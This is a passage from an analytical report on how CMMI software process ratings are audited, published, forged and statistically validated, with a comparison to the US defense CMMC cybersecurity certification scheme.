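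Depending on the grounds, the institute's executive steering committee may review the case before an appeals panel votes on it. The page does not name the members of either body or bar people who took part in the original decision from serving on them. The team that drafts investigation reports also handles appeals. By contrast, The Cyber AB's *Appeals Process*, which applies to the US defense cybersecurity program, excludes anyone involved in the disputed decision from the board that hears the appeal. The CMMI Institute's full appeals policy, reissued in May 2025, may contain a similar rule.

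### When cheating would pay

A lead appraiser who cared only about money would gain from inflating a rating if:

Gain from inflating > chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects it × cost of the penalty

Suppose an inflated rating would bring the lead appraiser $20,000 in future business, and an audit would detect the inflation half the time. The table shows how many of the 5,120 appraisals from 2025 the institute would have to audit to make cheating unprofitable. The cost of each penalty to the appraiser is invented.

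| Penalty | Cost to the lead appraiser | Chance of getting caught must exceed | Share of appraisals to audit | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decertification | $500,000 | 4% | 8% | About 410 |
| Suspension | $50,000 | 40% | 80% | About 4,100 |
| Warning | $0 | No chance is high enough | No share is high enough | No number is high enough |

A fairly small number of audits could be enough to deter inflated ratings if the institute usually revoked certificates for them, but it would need to audit most appraisals if it usually suspended people for a few months. It does not appear to publish how many audits it does or what penalties people actually receive. The one revocation that Hayes acknowledged in 2004 is too old and isolated to show the institute's current practice.

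An audit will do little to deter cheating if lead appraisers know about it before they decide on a level, because they can be honest in that appraisal and inflate the rating in the next. It may still catch honest mistakes. To deter cheating, the institute could choose some appraisals at random and announce the audits only after the lead appraisers had submitted their ratings. Auditors could not watch those appraisals, but they could still read the documents and interview the staff.

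This calculation probably makes cheating look more attractive than it is. Quality reviews and complaints can also expose an inflated rating, and a partner has its own license to protect. Many lead appraisers would refuse to cheat even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught.

### Whether the institute can police its own scheme

The institute writes the rules, collects fees, hires the auditors and decides the penalties. This arrangement is practical because the institute knows the model better than any outsider, has the records of every appraisal and can act without going to court. It also has a strong reason to protect the ratings, since its business depends on buyers' trust. It keeps its usage fee when it rejects an appraisal, so one rejection costs it little immediate income.

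But an inflated rating can damage the institute only if buyers hear about it, so the institute has more reason to punish cheating that comes to light than to search for hidden cheating. Strict enforcement could also drive away partners and their clients, who provide much of the institute's income.

The crackdown of the 2000s shows that pressure from buyers can matter a great deal. The SEI's reputation was already at stake in 2004, but Hayes said then that policing was not its job. The biggest changes came after the Defense Department, which both funded the SEI and bought from rated suppliers, found problems and demanded action. ISACA now owns the scheme, and no buyer appears to have the same power over it.

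The institute could give buyers more reason to trust it by publishing the number of audits and penalties each year, without naming anyone. It presumably has the figures already. They might be awkward to explain, since many penalties could mean either that cheating was common or that the institute was good at catching it. It would help buyers tell the difference if the institute reported random audits separately, along with how many found an inflated rating.

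## What the public can see: published, rejected and withdrawn ratings

Without public totals for audits or penalties, a buyer has to judge each rating from the records of that one appraisal. The most useful record is the Appraisal Disclosure Statement, which describes what the team appraised and gives the level it awarded. Buyers can also search the Published Appraisal Results System (PARS), the institute's public website of current ratings. But a supplier can keep its rating off the website, and the institute does not announce the appraisals it rejects.

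### The disclosure statement

When Koch wrote about the ratings in 2004, lead appraisers had just begun filing disclosure statements for CMMI appraisals. Each statement listed the parts of the organization and the projects that the team had assessed, and everyone who took part. The company did not have to show the statement to anyone.

Defense officials found the early statements too vague to help them choose suppliers. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a new version in 2006 added the percentage of projects sampled and made clear which part of a large corporation had earned the rating. Hayes explained that for levels 4 and 5, lead appraisers also had to list the processes that the unit managed statistically and the objectives these served. Buyers could then check whether the rated unit and its statistically managed processes were relevant to the work they needed.

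Today the lead appraiser and the sponsor complete the statement in the institute's online system. The CMMI Institute's publication policy, in force since January 2026, divides it into three authorizations:

1. The lead appraiser affirms that the statement is accurate and that the appraisal fully followed the method.
2. The sponsor affirms the scope, accuracy and validity period, and agrees to keep the appraisal records.
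3. Both choose whether to let the institute publish the rating on PARS and announce it on social media.

The sponsor and lead appraiser who sign the statement usually both want the unit to get its level, so their signatures are not independent confirmation. But the statement fixes the scope of the rating before the unit can use the rating in a bid. In *Can I Update My Appraisal Results After Submission to the SEI?* (2008), a blogger describes a client who had bid for a contract that required level 3 for a particular type of product development. The client's appraisal had covered a different type, so the client asked to reword the project descriptions in the published statement. The blogger refused, because nobody could change a statement after the sponsor and lead appraiser had signed and submitted it.

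### What PARS shows

Buyers once could not check a supplier's rating for themselves. The lead appraiser Ron Radice told Koch about a Chicago company that had hired an offshore supplier in 2003. The supplier claimed to be at level 4, but nobody had ever assessed it. The Chicago company could not have learned this from the SEI, which would not reveal which companies had been assessed.

By 2007, buyers could look up ratings on PARS. Publication had been optional, but the Defense Department by then required contractors to post their disclosure statements there before it would consider a recent appraisal. Under the institute's current policy, publication is optional again.

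The CMMI Institute calls PARS the definitive resource for checking that an appraisal is authentic and still valid, and updates it daily. Each entry identifies the organization, its sponsor and its level. The institute has rules for hiding proprietary data, so an entry may contain less than the full disclosure statement. Only benchmark and sustainment appraisals appear in PARS, according to the CMMI Institute's *Appraisals* page, so a buyer can't see how a supplier did in a practice appraisal.

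Before accepting an appraisal, the institute confirms that a certified lead appraiser led the team, the members had the required training and the lead appraiser submitted all the data. It also checks the main fields of the entry. A listing is therefore good evidence that a rating is official, but it doesn't mean that a second team looked at the same documents and agreed with the level.

The CMMI Institute warns that PARS contains "most but not all" of the appraisals that gave ratings. Companies that want to advertise their ratings have a good reason to publish them, because only published ratings come with an Appraisal Mark, a logo that includes the level, expiration date and a reference number. Under the CMMI Institute's sponsor agreement, a company that posts its result online must display the mark with a link to PARS.

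Some companies also display a certificate. Siemens (2024), for example, has one for a unit called Advanta China Development, which reached level 3 on May 30, 2024. It lists the expiration date, the appraisal's ID number, and the names of the lead appraiser and sponsor, so a buyer could check the appraisal on PARS and look up the lead appraiser in the institute's directory. The certificate does not include the number of projects the team examined. For that, it refers readers to the disclosure statement, which is "available with the organization."

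### How long a rating lasts

A rating from a benchmark appraisal lasts three years, and one from a sustainment appraisal lasts two. To avoid a gap between ratings, a unit must complete the sustainment appraisal and have it accepted before the old rating expires, according to the CMMI Institute's *Appraisals* page. The institute's review normally takes up to 30 days, so a careful unit will finish the appraisal at least a month before the expiry date.

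A unit may have three sustainment appraisals in a row, so it could go about nine years between full appraisals (3 + 2 + 2 + 2). Most experts Koch consulted in 2004 thought a company was probably no longer at the same level after two years. Some Indian suppliers were then hiring 50 to 60 developers a week, and at 50 a week a company would add 7,800 people before a three-year rating expired. Units that have changed a lot do not qualify for a sustainment appraisal, but that rule only matters when the current rating is about to run out.

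The institute removes each entry from PARS when the rating expires. This prevents a supplier from passing off an old rating as current, but a buyer who finds no entry can't tell whether the supplier ever had a rating.

### Why a supplier may be missing from PARS

Apart from expired ratings, a supplier may be missing from PARS for four very different reasons.

| What happened | Genuine documents the supplier may have | What a buyer can find out |
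|---|---|---|
| Nobody appraised it | None | The institute will confirm that a certificate is false |
| It has a rating but did not publish it | Disclosure statement, findings, performance report and the institute's approval | The scope, level and weaknesses, if the supplier shares the documents |
| The institute rejected its appraisal | Findings and a signed disclosure statement, but no approval | That the supplier cannot show an approval |
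| Its entry was withdrawn | The same as for an unpublished rating | That the rating was once public, if someone saved the entry |

A buyer can email the CMMI Institute about a suspicious certificate. If the institute has not approved a matching appraisal, it tells the buyer that the certificate and the claimed level are illegitimate. The buyer gets the same answer whether the supplier invented its rating or the institute rejected a real appraisal. This may be enough for the buyer, since the supplier has no valid rating in either case.

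Genuine but unpublished ratings are harder to check. Some suppliers may not publish because their clients are confidential, and others may have missed their target and prefer not to advertise a lower level. The institute warns in its stewardship statement that it cannot support claims about an appraisal that is not on PARS, so the buyer has to rely mainly on documents from the supplier.

Those documents can mislead a buyer, because a supplier could have a complete signed set for a rating that the institute never accepted. The team presents its findings before the institute reviews the results, and the sponsor signs the disclosure statement at the end of the conduct phase. The institute gives its approval in writing, so a buyer should ask for the written approval as well.

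A rejection does not necessarily mean that anyone cheated. The CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Project and Organizational Support Function Eligibility* describes several appraisals that the institute rejected because they included projects closed or inactive for more than six months, which the rulebook forbids. The appraised units may have been working at the level they claimed, but the appraisal teams had looked at the wrong projects. Nobody has to tell the buyer whether a rejection was for a mistake like this or for fraudulent evidence.

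Entries can also disappear for innocent reasons. A partner may ask the institute to take down a client's entry for as long as the client likes, and later to restore it. After that, the institute refuses further requests, so a company cannot repeatedly hide and restore its rating. The policy does not require the partner to give the public a reason. The rating may remain valid, because taking down an entry does not cancel the appraisal.

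The CMMI Institute can also remove an entry on its own initiative, or keep one that the company wants removed. For example, it may take down a rating if someone submitted data in the appraisal system on behalf of another person. PARS does not appear to mark such removals, so a buyer could easily mistake a supplier whose rating was removed as a penalty for one that chose to keep its rating private.

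### Documents a buyer should request

The institute advises buyers who require CMMI to ask bidders for the disclosure statement, the final findings and the performance report. The disclosure statement shows whether the rating covers the part of the company that would do the work. The findings describe the unit's strengths and weaknesses, and the performance report describes the improvements the unit claims to have made. The institute's advice still refers to the version 2.0 forms.

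Suppose a city wants to hire the payroll unit's parent company. The disclosure statement might show that the level 3 rating covers only the sixty people in the payroll unit, while a different office would build the city's system. If the rating does cover the office that would build the system, the findings might show that the office rarely records the reasons for its estimates. The city could then ask how the office estimated the price in its bid.

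However, team members are not allowed to reveal which project a finding came from. This protects staff who speak openly, but it prevents the city from learning whether the weak estimates came from a project like its own. Presentations can also hide problems. One lead appraiser told Koch that companies made appraisers condense detailed findings into "fluffernutters" that glossed over important details. Lead appraisers must now report every weakness, which should make problems harder to hide.

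### False claims, forged certificates and revoked licenses

Some suppliers exaggerate a genuine rating. In 2004, the SEI's Jay Douglass told Koch that no company would claim a level for its whole organization. Koch quickly found four that did, including Cognizant and Satyam, and none explained which offices or projects had been assessed. Service companies interviewed for the article made similar claims, although appraisal teams had examined only 10% to 30% of their projects. The companies argued that all their staff followed the same central process, which would be a reasonable argument if they could show that new offices and staff did follow it.

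Other suppliers use forged certificates. The CMMI Institute does not issue certificates to appraised organizations. It lets partners make their own but advises against this, because people can misuse them. In 2018, it named four companies that had issued false certificates without any authority to offer appraisals:

- Quality System Assessments International Limited
- Vintage Certifications Inc.
- UKCert Certification and Inspection
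- Regal Register (UK) Limited

Some forgers altered real certificates that lead appraisers had given to other clients. The altered certificates named genuine lead appraisers and partners, who knew nothing about them. A buyer therefore has to check both that the lead appraiser is in the directory and that the appraisal itself exists.

In a few cases, lead appraisers or partners themselves had issued certificates with maturity levels to companies that nobody had appraised. The institute ended their certifications and partner agreements but did not disclose their names, their countries or the number of cases. In the best-documented earlier case, the SEI revoked a license for an improper level 4. Hayes acknowledged the case in 2004, also without giving a name.

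Public sources do not appear to name any lead appraiser who has lost a certificate since then, or to record a mass removal of ratings in China or anywhere else. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because the institute shares the lessons of its audits without identifying people or organizations. It removes suspended lead appraisers from its directory, but a buyer who can't find a name there won't know whether that person was suspended, retired or lost a partner's sponsorship.

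### Ratings by level and country

The CMMI Institute's figures for 2025 can be compared with those the CMMI Institute published a year earlier.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals | 4,548 | 5,120 |
| Level 3 | 77% | 75% |
| Level 5 | 21% | 24% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 4 together | 2% | 1% |
| China | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| United States | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| India | 6.2% | 6.8% |

In 2025, about 3,840 appraisals resulted in a level 3 rating and 1,230 in a level 5 rating, while only about 50 resulted in any other rating. Level 5 appraisals grew by roughly 29% in a year, more than twice as fast as appraisals overall.

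The country figures refer to appraised units and need some caution. The institute reports that activity in China grew by 9% in 2025, but applying the table's percentages to the appraisal totals gives about 17%. The institute lists countries and levels separately, so its figures do not show whether level 5 is more common in China than elsewhere.

A scale that measured ordinary differences among organizations would probably produce more level 2 and level 4 ratings than this. Any explanation of the results has to cover both why units aim for levels 3 and 5 and why so few that aim for level 3 fall short.

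### Why units aim for levels 3 and 5

Units choose a target level before the appraisal begins. The institute describes levels 3 and 5 as the most widely "chosen". If the payroll unit needs level 3, it has little reason to pay a team to look for level 4 practices, even if it has some. The rating then shows that the unit met its target, but not whether it could have reached a higher level.

Buyers influence which level a supplier aims for when they require level 3 or level 5. A supplier gains little from level 2 if its customers require level 3. A supplier that has already learned to manage its work statistically may as well continue to level 5, which is easier to advertise than level 4.

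The recent fall in the United States fits this explanation. The institute attributes it mainly to the government shutdown and the Department of Government Efficiency's disruption of federal contracting. If suppliers wanted ratings only to improve their work, trouble with federal contracts would have mattered less. But companies that lose contracts also have less money for improvement, so the fall does not prove that they wanted ratings only for bids.

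Contract requirements or government subsidies for companies that reach a level could also explain much of the demand in China, but there appears to be no good public evidence of how much either contributes. China's large share could reflect a large software industry with customers who ask for CMMI, so it is not by itself evidence of inflated ratings. Frank Koch's complaint about Chinese consultancies that sold ratings is more than twenty years old and comes from one lead appraiser.

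### Why so few units fall short

A unit that aims for level 3 and misses would normally end up at level 1 or 2. Only about 50 approved appraisals in 2025 ended at level 1, 2 or 4, so at most about 1.3% of approved attempts at level 3 failed. Failures at level 5 are harder to count, because a unit that aimed for level 5 and reached only level 3 would look like any other level 3 unit.

There are three plausible reasons for such a low failure rate. Suppose 1,000 units want level 3, but only 700 deserve it.

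- **Preparation:** The other 300 discover their problems in a rehearsal and postpone the appraisal. Teams appraise 700 units, and all of them pass.
- **Unseen failures:** Teams begin to appraise all 1,000 units, but 300 appraisals end in cancellation or rejection. The institute approves 700 ratings.
- **Inflation:** Teams appraise all 1,000 units and give every one of them level 3, including the 300 that do not deserve it.

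The public would see only successful appraisals in every case. A buyer could trust the ratings in the first two cases, but in the third, 30% of the ratings would be wrong. The truth is probably a mixture of these cases. Preparation must explain part of the low failure rate, since clients can wait until they expect to pass. The published figures also cover only approved appraisals.

The California appraisal is a rare public example of a supplier that did not reach level 3. The customer had commissioned the appraisal, so Deloitte, the supplier, could not wait to be appraised until it was ready. But the project was already in trouble, so the result does not show how an ordinary supplier would do under the same conditions.

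More detailed records could help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Targets chosen in advance | The planned and final level of every appraisal |
| Contract requirements | The level each unit's customers required, and whether demand changed when the requirement did |
| Preparation | Rehearsals and postponements before each benchmark appraisal |
| Unseen failures | The number of appraisals that were planned, canceled and rejected |
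| Inflation | New ratings of randomly chosen units by teams that do not know the first result |

The institute probably has much of this information already. Lead appraisers must enter their plans before the conduct phase, so the institute could count the appraisals that began but never led to a rating. It also keeps a history of each unit. In *Prior Appraisals*, it asks lead appraisers to link each new appraisal to earlier ones, including rehearsals submitted as evaluation appraisals.

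Reviewers have repeatedly found earlier appraisals that lead appraisers had not reported in these histories, sometimes with the same sponsor. Many of these may be oversights, but the institute warns that in extreme cases a missing appraisal could indicate a serious ethics problem. For example, a sponsor who failed with a strict lead appraiser could hire a more lenient one and not disclose the first attempt.

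Even complete histories would not show whether the successful units deserved their levels. If the payroll unit passed after two rehearsals, it may have fixed its estimates, or its lead appraiser may have given up objecting to them. To tell the difference, a second team would have to examine the same evidence without knowing the first team's decision.

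## How reliable the ratings are and what they predict

There is little public evidence on whether a second team would give the same rating, and most of it concerns models older than today's CMMI. In the 1990s, researchers had assessors separately rate the same work under a related international standard, and the assessors usually agreed fairly well. Other researchers compared maturity levels with defects, cost and schedule. Organizations at higher levels tended to do better, but nobody could show that the practices that earned them those levels were the reason.

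### Whether the parts of a rating fit together

If a maturity level describes something real about an organization, the process areas that belong to it should usually pass or fail together, just as pupils who are good at fractions are usually good at decimals. Statisticians call this internal consistency, and testing it requires only one appraisal team.

Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, measured it in 676 assessments that lead appraisers had reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. The assessments used the CMM for software, which CMMI later replaced. In each one, the team had marked process areas as satisfied (1) or not satisfied (0). Jung and Goldenson calculated a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

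α = N ÷ (N − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the areas ÷ variance of the total scores)

N is the number of process areas, and variance measures how widely marks differ from one organization to another. If marks in different areas are uncorrelated, the variance of the organizations' total marks equals the sum of the variances for each area, and alpha is 0. If each organization passes or fails every area, the totals vary much more, and alpha is 1. Jung and Goldenson set a minimum of 0.9, a common recommendation for scores that affect important decisions.

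| Process areas | Number of areas | Assessments | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 5 | 676 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 7 | 408 | 0.96 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 5 | 78 | 0.97 |

Jung and Goldenson recalculated the figures on 1,000 random half-samples and found little change. They thought the most likely explanation was that the assessors were well trained, used a standard method and understood the model well.

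But a high alpha does not show that two teams would agree. For example, two teams might each assess the same four organizations on five process areas.

| | Organization A | Organization B | Organization C | Organization D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas passed, first team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Areas passed, second team | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For each team, every area has a variance of 0.25, so the five variances sum to 1.25, and the totals have a variance of 6.25. Alpha is therefore 5/4 × (1 − 1.25/6.25) = 1. Each team's ratings are perfectly consistent across areas, even though the two teams disagree about every organization. A team could produce ratings this consistent by letting an early impression of an organization influence every later judgment. Organizations also tend to prepare for a whole level at once, which would raise alpha even if the judgments were sound.

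The 1987 questionnaire shows how little alpha can reveal. Contractors could cram for it, yet Jung and Goldenson cite two high estimates of its alpha, 0.90 and 0.94.

They also used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of items that vary together. The level 2 areas formed one group and the level 3 areas another, as the model's designers had intended, but the areas for levels 4 and 5 formed a single group. This could mean that the two top levels measure much the same thing, since both depend on statistical management. But the evidence is thin, because few organizations could show a difference between the two. Of the 78 that teams had assessed on every level, 52 were at level 5 and only eight at level 4. Almost no units receive a level 4 rating today, so a new study would have the same problem.

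### Whether two assessors agree

Testing agreement requires at least two people to rate the same work separately. The percentage of ratings on which they agree can be misleading.

| | Second appraiser passes it | Second appraiser fails it |
|---|---|---|
| First appraiser passes it | 85 | 5 |
| First appraiser fails it | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 practices, which sounds impressive. But each of them passes 90% of the practices, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. They would both pass a practice 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82% agreement by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

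κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two appraisers' kappa is 0.44 because, of the 15 practices that at least one of them failed, both failed only five.

Researchers calculated kappa in trials of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for assessing software processes, also known as SPICE. A SPICE assessment rates each process separately, whereas a CMMI maturity level covers a whole unit. But assessors for both examine similar evidence and use a similar four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". In the trials, the assessors attended the same interviews and read the same documents. Each then rated the processes without discussing them, before meeting the others to agree on a final rating for the client.

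*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) combined four of these studies, which covered 19 projects in seven European organizations. They produced 70 usable values of kappa, each for one process in one project, such as testing in the payroll unit's tax project. The median was 0.62, with a quarter of the values at 0.44 or lower and a quarter above 0.78. On a scale that medical researchers use to judge how well doctors agree on diagnoses, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, so most of the assessors agreed reasonably well.

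El Emam also called values above 0.78 excellent, but only because they were in the top quarter of the trials, which does not make them good enough to decide who wins a contract. El Emam left out one result because an assessor had been extremely biased. This is reasonable in a benchmark for normal assessments, but a buyer would want to know how often such bias occurs.

One of the four studies, *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (El Emam, Briand and Smith, 1996), looked more closely at bias. Two assessors, one from inside the organization and one from outside, rated 15 processes, some of them more than once. Their agreement fell below the researchers' minimum on six of the 15. On three of those six, one assessor consistently gave higher ratings than the other.

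Agreement was better when both assessors came from outside. In *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997) studied two assessors who made 40 sets of ratings in two units of the drug company Sanofi. A version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 for the qualities the assessors judged, and was 0.70 for the resulting capability levels. One assessor had 14 years' experience in the software industry and the other had three. But the same pair did all the ratings, so the results may reflect those two people more than assessors in general. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) also found generally high agreement, except on one practice where assessors often differed.

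Assessors thought the lead assessor mattered most to reliability. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes a survey of 26 people at a SPICE meeting in Mexico, who judged how strongly 23 factors affected reliability. The lead assessor's experience and competence ranked first, with 92% rating its influence as high. Whether assessors came from inside or outside the organization ranked last, at 12%, even though the study by El Emam, Briand and Smith had found this kind of bias.

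The survey measured opinions, but El Emam and Goldenson also report some experimental evidence. In one training course, inexperienced assessors gave quite different ratings from experienced ones. In another study, assessors agreed more about weak processes if they saw all the evidence before rating any process. More agreement could also save money, because assessors who start with similar ratings need less time to reach consensus.

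### What the trials leave untested

Both assessors in the SPICE trials saw the same evidence, so kappa measured only how consistently they judged it. Two CMMI teams could also differ because they examined different projects, interviewed different people or asked different questions. The teams would probably agree less often than those assessors did, although a team of four might be more consistent than a single assessor.

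According to El Emam and Goldenson, a critic of the SEI's early evaluations of contractors complained that different teams had reached inconsistent results about the same organization. The reply, in another report, was that the teams had often looked at different parts of the organization or interviewed different people, so nobody should have expected identical results. The inconsistency may therefore not reflect poor judgment by the assessors, but it is still a problem for a buyer who receives only one of the results.

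Sending two complete teams would be a better test, but it would cost much more. The staff might also learn from the first interviews what the second team wanted to hear.

SCAMPI's developers hoped different teams would rate more consistently, but evidence on whether they succeeded is hard to find. The closest equivalent to the SPICE trials is a pilot appraisal for CMMI that Jung and Goldenson mention in an appendix. Two teams worked in parallel on a full level 5 appraisal, and each prepared its own findings. They disagreed on only five of the 79 goals, in each case because new material in the model was difficult to interpret.

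Agreement on 94% of goals is encouraging, but kappa could still vary widely. If both teams found about half the goals unsatisfied, kappa would be about 0.87. If one team found every goal satisfied and the other found five unsatisfied, kappa would be 0. In the second case the teams would also have disagreed about the level, because a unit had to satisfy every goal to reach level 5. Jung and Goldenson do not report how many goals each team found unsatisfied. A single pilot, with teams that knew they were part of a test, is also weak evidence about thousands of commercial appraisals.

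### Defects, cost and schedule

Two appraisal teams could agree perfectly on a rating that is unrelated to how well the organization performs. El Emam and Goldenson reviewed the studies of this relationship up to 1999, when Goldenson worked at the SEI. They concluded that organizations with better processes tended to perform better, though the size of the benefit varied and some results were weak.

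Some of the most useful data came from old US Air Force contracts, because contractors had to report cost and schedule in a standard form. El Emam and Goldenson printed figures for 25 projects. The cost index divides the budgeted value of the completed work by its actual cost. An index of 1 means a project is on budget, and 0.8 means it got 80 cents' worth of planned work for each dollar. The schedule index similarly compares completed work with scheduled work. The table shows medians calculated from these figures.

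| Contractor's maturity level | Projects | Median distance of cost index from 1 | Median distance of schedule index from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Level 3 projects came much closer to their budgets than level 2 projects, but no closer to their schedules. Six of the 11 level 2 projects cost less than planned, so coming closer to budget did not necessarily mean costing less.

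The sample is small, with only three projects at level 1 and none above level 3, and a project examined twice could appear twice. More importantly for buyers, assessors had examined all 25 projects, and the cost data came from the 12 months around the assessment. The figures therefore do not show whether a rating predicts how a contractor will perform on its next project.

El Emam and Goldenson excluded projects whose ratings came from evaluations of contractors for buyers, because an organization can get a different result from such an evaluation than from an assessment meant to help it improve. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the ratings most similar to the CMMI ratings that buyers use.

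Their review also describes several other studies:

- Goldenson and Herbsleb surveyed people whose organizations had received CMM ratings. Those at higher levels reported better product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction, morale and ability to meet schedules. The difference in meeting budgets was not statistically significant.
- A study within one company found that projects delivered fewer defects if they followed more of the CMM's practices, after allowing for the size of the product and the ability of the staff.
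- Clark found that projects needed less effort when they satisfied more of the CMM's goals, after allowing for factors such as size and experience.
- McGarry and colleagues compared 15 projects in one organization. Better processes went with better results, but the evidence was not strong.
- Jones compared clients of a consultancy on its own seven-level scale. From the bottom level to the top, productivity rose by 350%, defects fell by 90% and schedules shortened by 70%.

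Jones's figures are by far the most impressive but also among the least certain. Many clients had not recorded how much effort their projects took, so the consultancy asked staff to reconstruct it from memory. For companies that did not count defects, it extrapolated from similar companies that did.

The studies also disagree about what improves. In the survey, organizations at higher levels were better at meeting schedules but not clearly better at meeting budgets, while the Air Force figures show the reverse for levels 2 and 3. This could be because the survey relied on people's opinions of their own organizations. Two studies suggest that gains shrink as processes improve, which would make the move to level 5 less valuable than the first steps up the scale. But El Emam and Goldenson cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since a project with few defects has little room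 to improve.

The benefits may also be smaller for small organizations. In studies of SPICE ratings, better processes were associated with better performance mainly in organizations with more than 50 information technology staff. Other researchers found that size made no difference. This matters for CMMI because most rated units are small, though some belong to much larger companies.

None of the studies in the review proved that better processes caused better performance. A company with excellent programmers might find it easier both to earn a high level and to write good software. Success stories are also more likely to become public, and companies with poor processes often lack the records researchers would need to study them. El Emam and Goldenson also knew of no study that had tested whether results vary less from project to project at higher levels, which is one of the main benefits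 level 4 is supposed to bring.

### The survey of 89 applications

A survey from the early 2000s seems to contradict the research on defects. Reasoning, an automated software inspection company, examined the code of 89 applications. Koch reported in 2004 that the company found no average difference in defect rates between developers that claimed a CMM level and those that did not, and that developers at level 5 had the highest rates.

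Reasoning then sent the code back for repair and inspected it again. Code from the developers with CMM levels had improved, while code from the others had not. The first inspection suggests that a level is a poor guide to the quality of new code. The second suggests that organizations with a level may be better at fixing problems once they know about them.

The survey has serious weaknesses. The developers stated their own levels, at a time when some companies were inventing or exaggerating them. If several of the "level 5" developers had no valid rating, the survey would have underestimated the benefit of a real level 5 rating. Developers at level 5 may also have taken on more complicated work, and Koch's article does not mention any adjustment for size or difficulty. Nor does it give the number of applications at each level. The study within one company adjusted for size and ability, so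 its finding that good practices go with fewer defects is more convincing, but it may not apply to other companies.

### The institute's figure of 92%

The most recent and most favorable evidence is the CMMI Institute's 2026 technical report. In it, the Institute announced that organizations using CMMI had achieved 92% of their performance objectives, counting 88% already achieved and 4% "soon to be achieved". The total covers 83,379 objectives from six years of appraisals, or between three and four per appraisal.

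The institute also reported how much performance had improved on the most popular measures.

| Measure | Mean improvement | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per unit of output | 22% | 18% |
| Cost variance | 15% | 7% |
| Schedule variance | 13% | 7% |
| Productivity | 13% | 10% |
| On-time delivery | 9% | 6% |
| Customer satisfaction | 8% | 6% |

The CMMI Institute removed the highest 10% of improvements on each measure before calculating these averages, so a few very large claims do not inflate them. But the report is inconsistent in at least one place, since another passage gives the mean improvement in defects as about 28%.

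A success rate of 92% is hard to interpret because the organizations chose their own objectives. A payroll unit that aims to reduce its defects by 5% and does so counts as a success, while a unit that aims for 50% and manages 40% counts as a failure, although it improved far more. Some units may even meet an objective without improving at all. The median improvement in contract compliance, a rarely chosen measure, was 0%, perhaps because many units already complied with their contracts and only aimed to keep doing so.

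The institute describes the results as independently validated, but the appraisal teams did the validating, and those teams often include the organization's own employees. A team can check that the payroll unit recorded fewer defects, but it is less likely to object that the target was too easy or that the unit had started counting defects differently.

Even if the figures are correct, they do not show that CMMI caused the improvement. The CMMI Institute gives no results for similar organizations that did not use CMMI, and many of those probably improved too as their tools got better and their staff gained experience. Units can also postpone an appraisal until their performance looks good. The institute does not break the results down by maturity level either, so a buyer cannot tell whether units at level 5 improved more than those at level 3.

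The institute could publish that breakdown from data it already has, but it would measure only improvement. A unit that cuts its defects from 50 to 40 per thousand lines of code has improved by 20% but may still perform worse than its competitors. A large buyer, such as a defense ministry, could run a more useful test with its own records. It could record each supplier's level when it signs a contract, then compare the suppliers' costs, delays and defects on projects of similar size and difficulty. The suppliers would not choose the objectives, and the appraisal teams would not judge the results.

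## How the US defense cybersecurity scheme divides the same powers

The US Defense Department, which pressed the SEI to tighten CMMI ratings in the 2000s, now has its own rating scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Like CMMI, CMMC uses certified assessors to rate contractors by level, but it rates how well they protect government information. The CMMI Institute writes its own standard and certifies and disciplines its appraisers, while in CMMC a federal rule divides these powers among several bodies.

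### What CMMC rates

*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), has three levels.

| Level | Security requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor itself or an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | 24 more | Government assessors |

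A program manager at the Defense Department, the buyer, chooses the level for each contract, based mainly on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do.

A rating covers the information systems that handle the protected data, which may be only some of a company's computers. If the payroll unit won a contract to process soldiers' pay, assessors would examine the systems that hold or protect the soldiers' records, but not a separate network that the unit uses for other clients.

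Assessors mark each requirement as met or not met, with no grade like CMMI's Largely Met. A requirement is met only if the contractor satisfies every applicable objective listed under it. This leaves assessors less room for judgment than a CMMI appraisal does, though they still have to decide whether the evidence satisfies each objective. A contractor that misses a few requirements may get a conditional level 2 rating and 180 days to fix them.

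### Who holds each power

| Power | CMMI | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | CMMI Institute | The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, writes most of the requirements. The Defense Department decides which apply. |
| Training and certifying assessors | CMMI Institute | The assessor-certification organization, now ISACA |
| Approving firms | CMMI Institute | The accreditation body, the Cyber AB |
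| Carrying out assessments | A lead appraiser and team | An assessment firm at level 2, government assessors at level 3 |
| Checking the work | CMMI Institute | The firm's own reviewer, the accreditation body and the Defense Department |
| Hearing appeals | CMMI Institute | Depends on the decision |

The accreditation body cannot approve a firm by itself. The Defense Department first checks the firm for foreign ownership or influence. Government assessors then examine the firm's own computers against the level 2 requirements, so every firm that gives level 2 ratings has been through the same kind of assessment itself.

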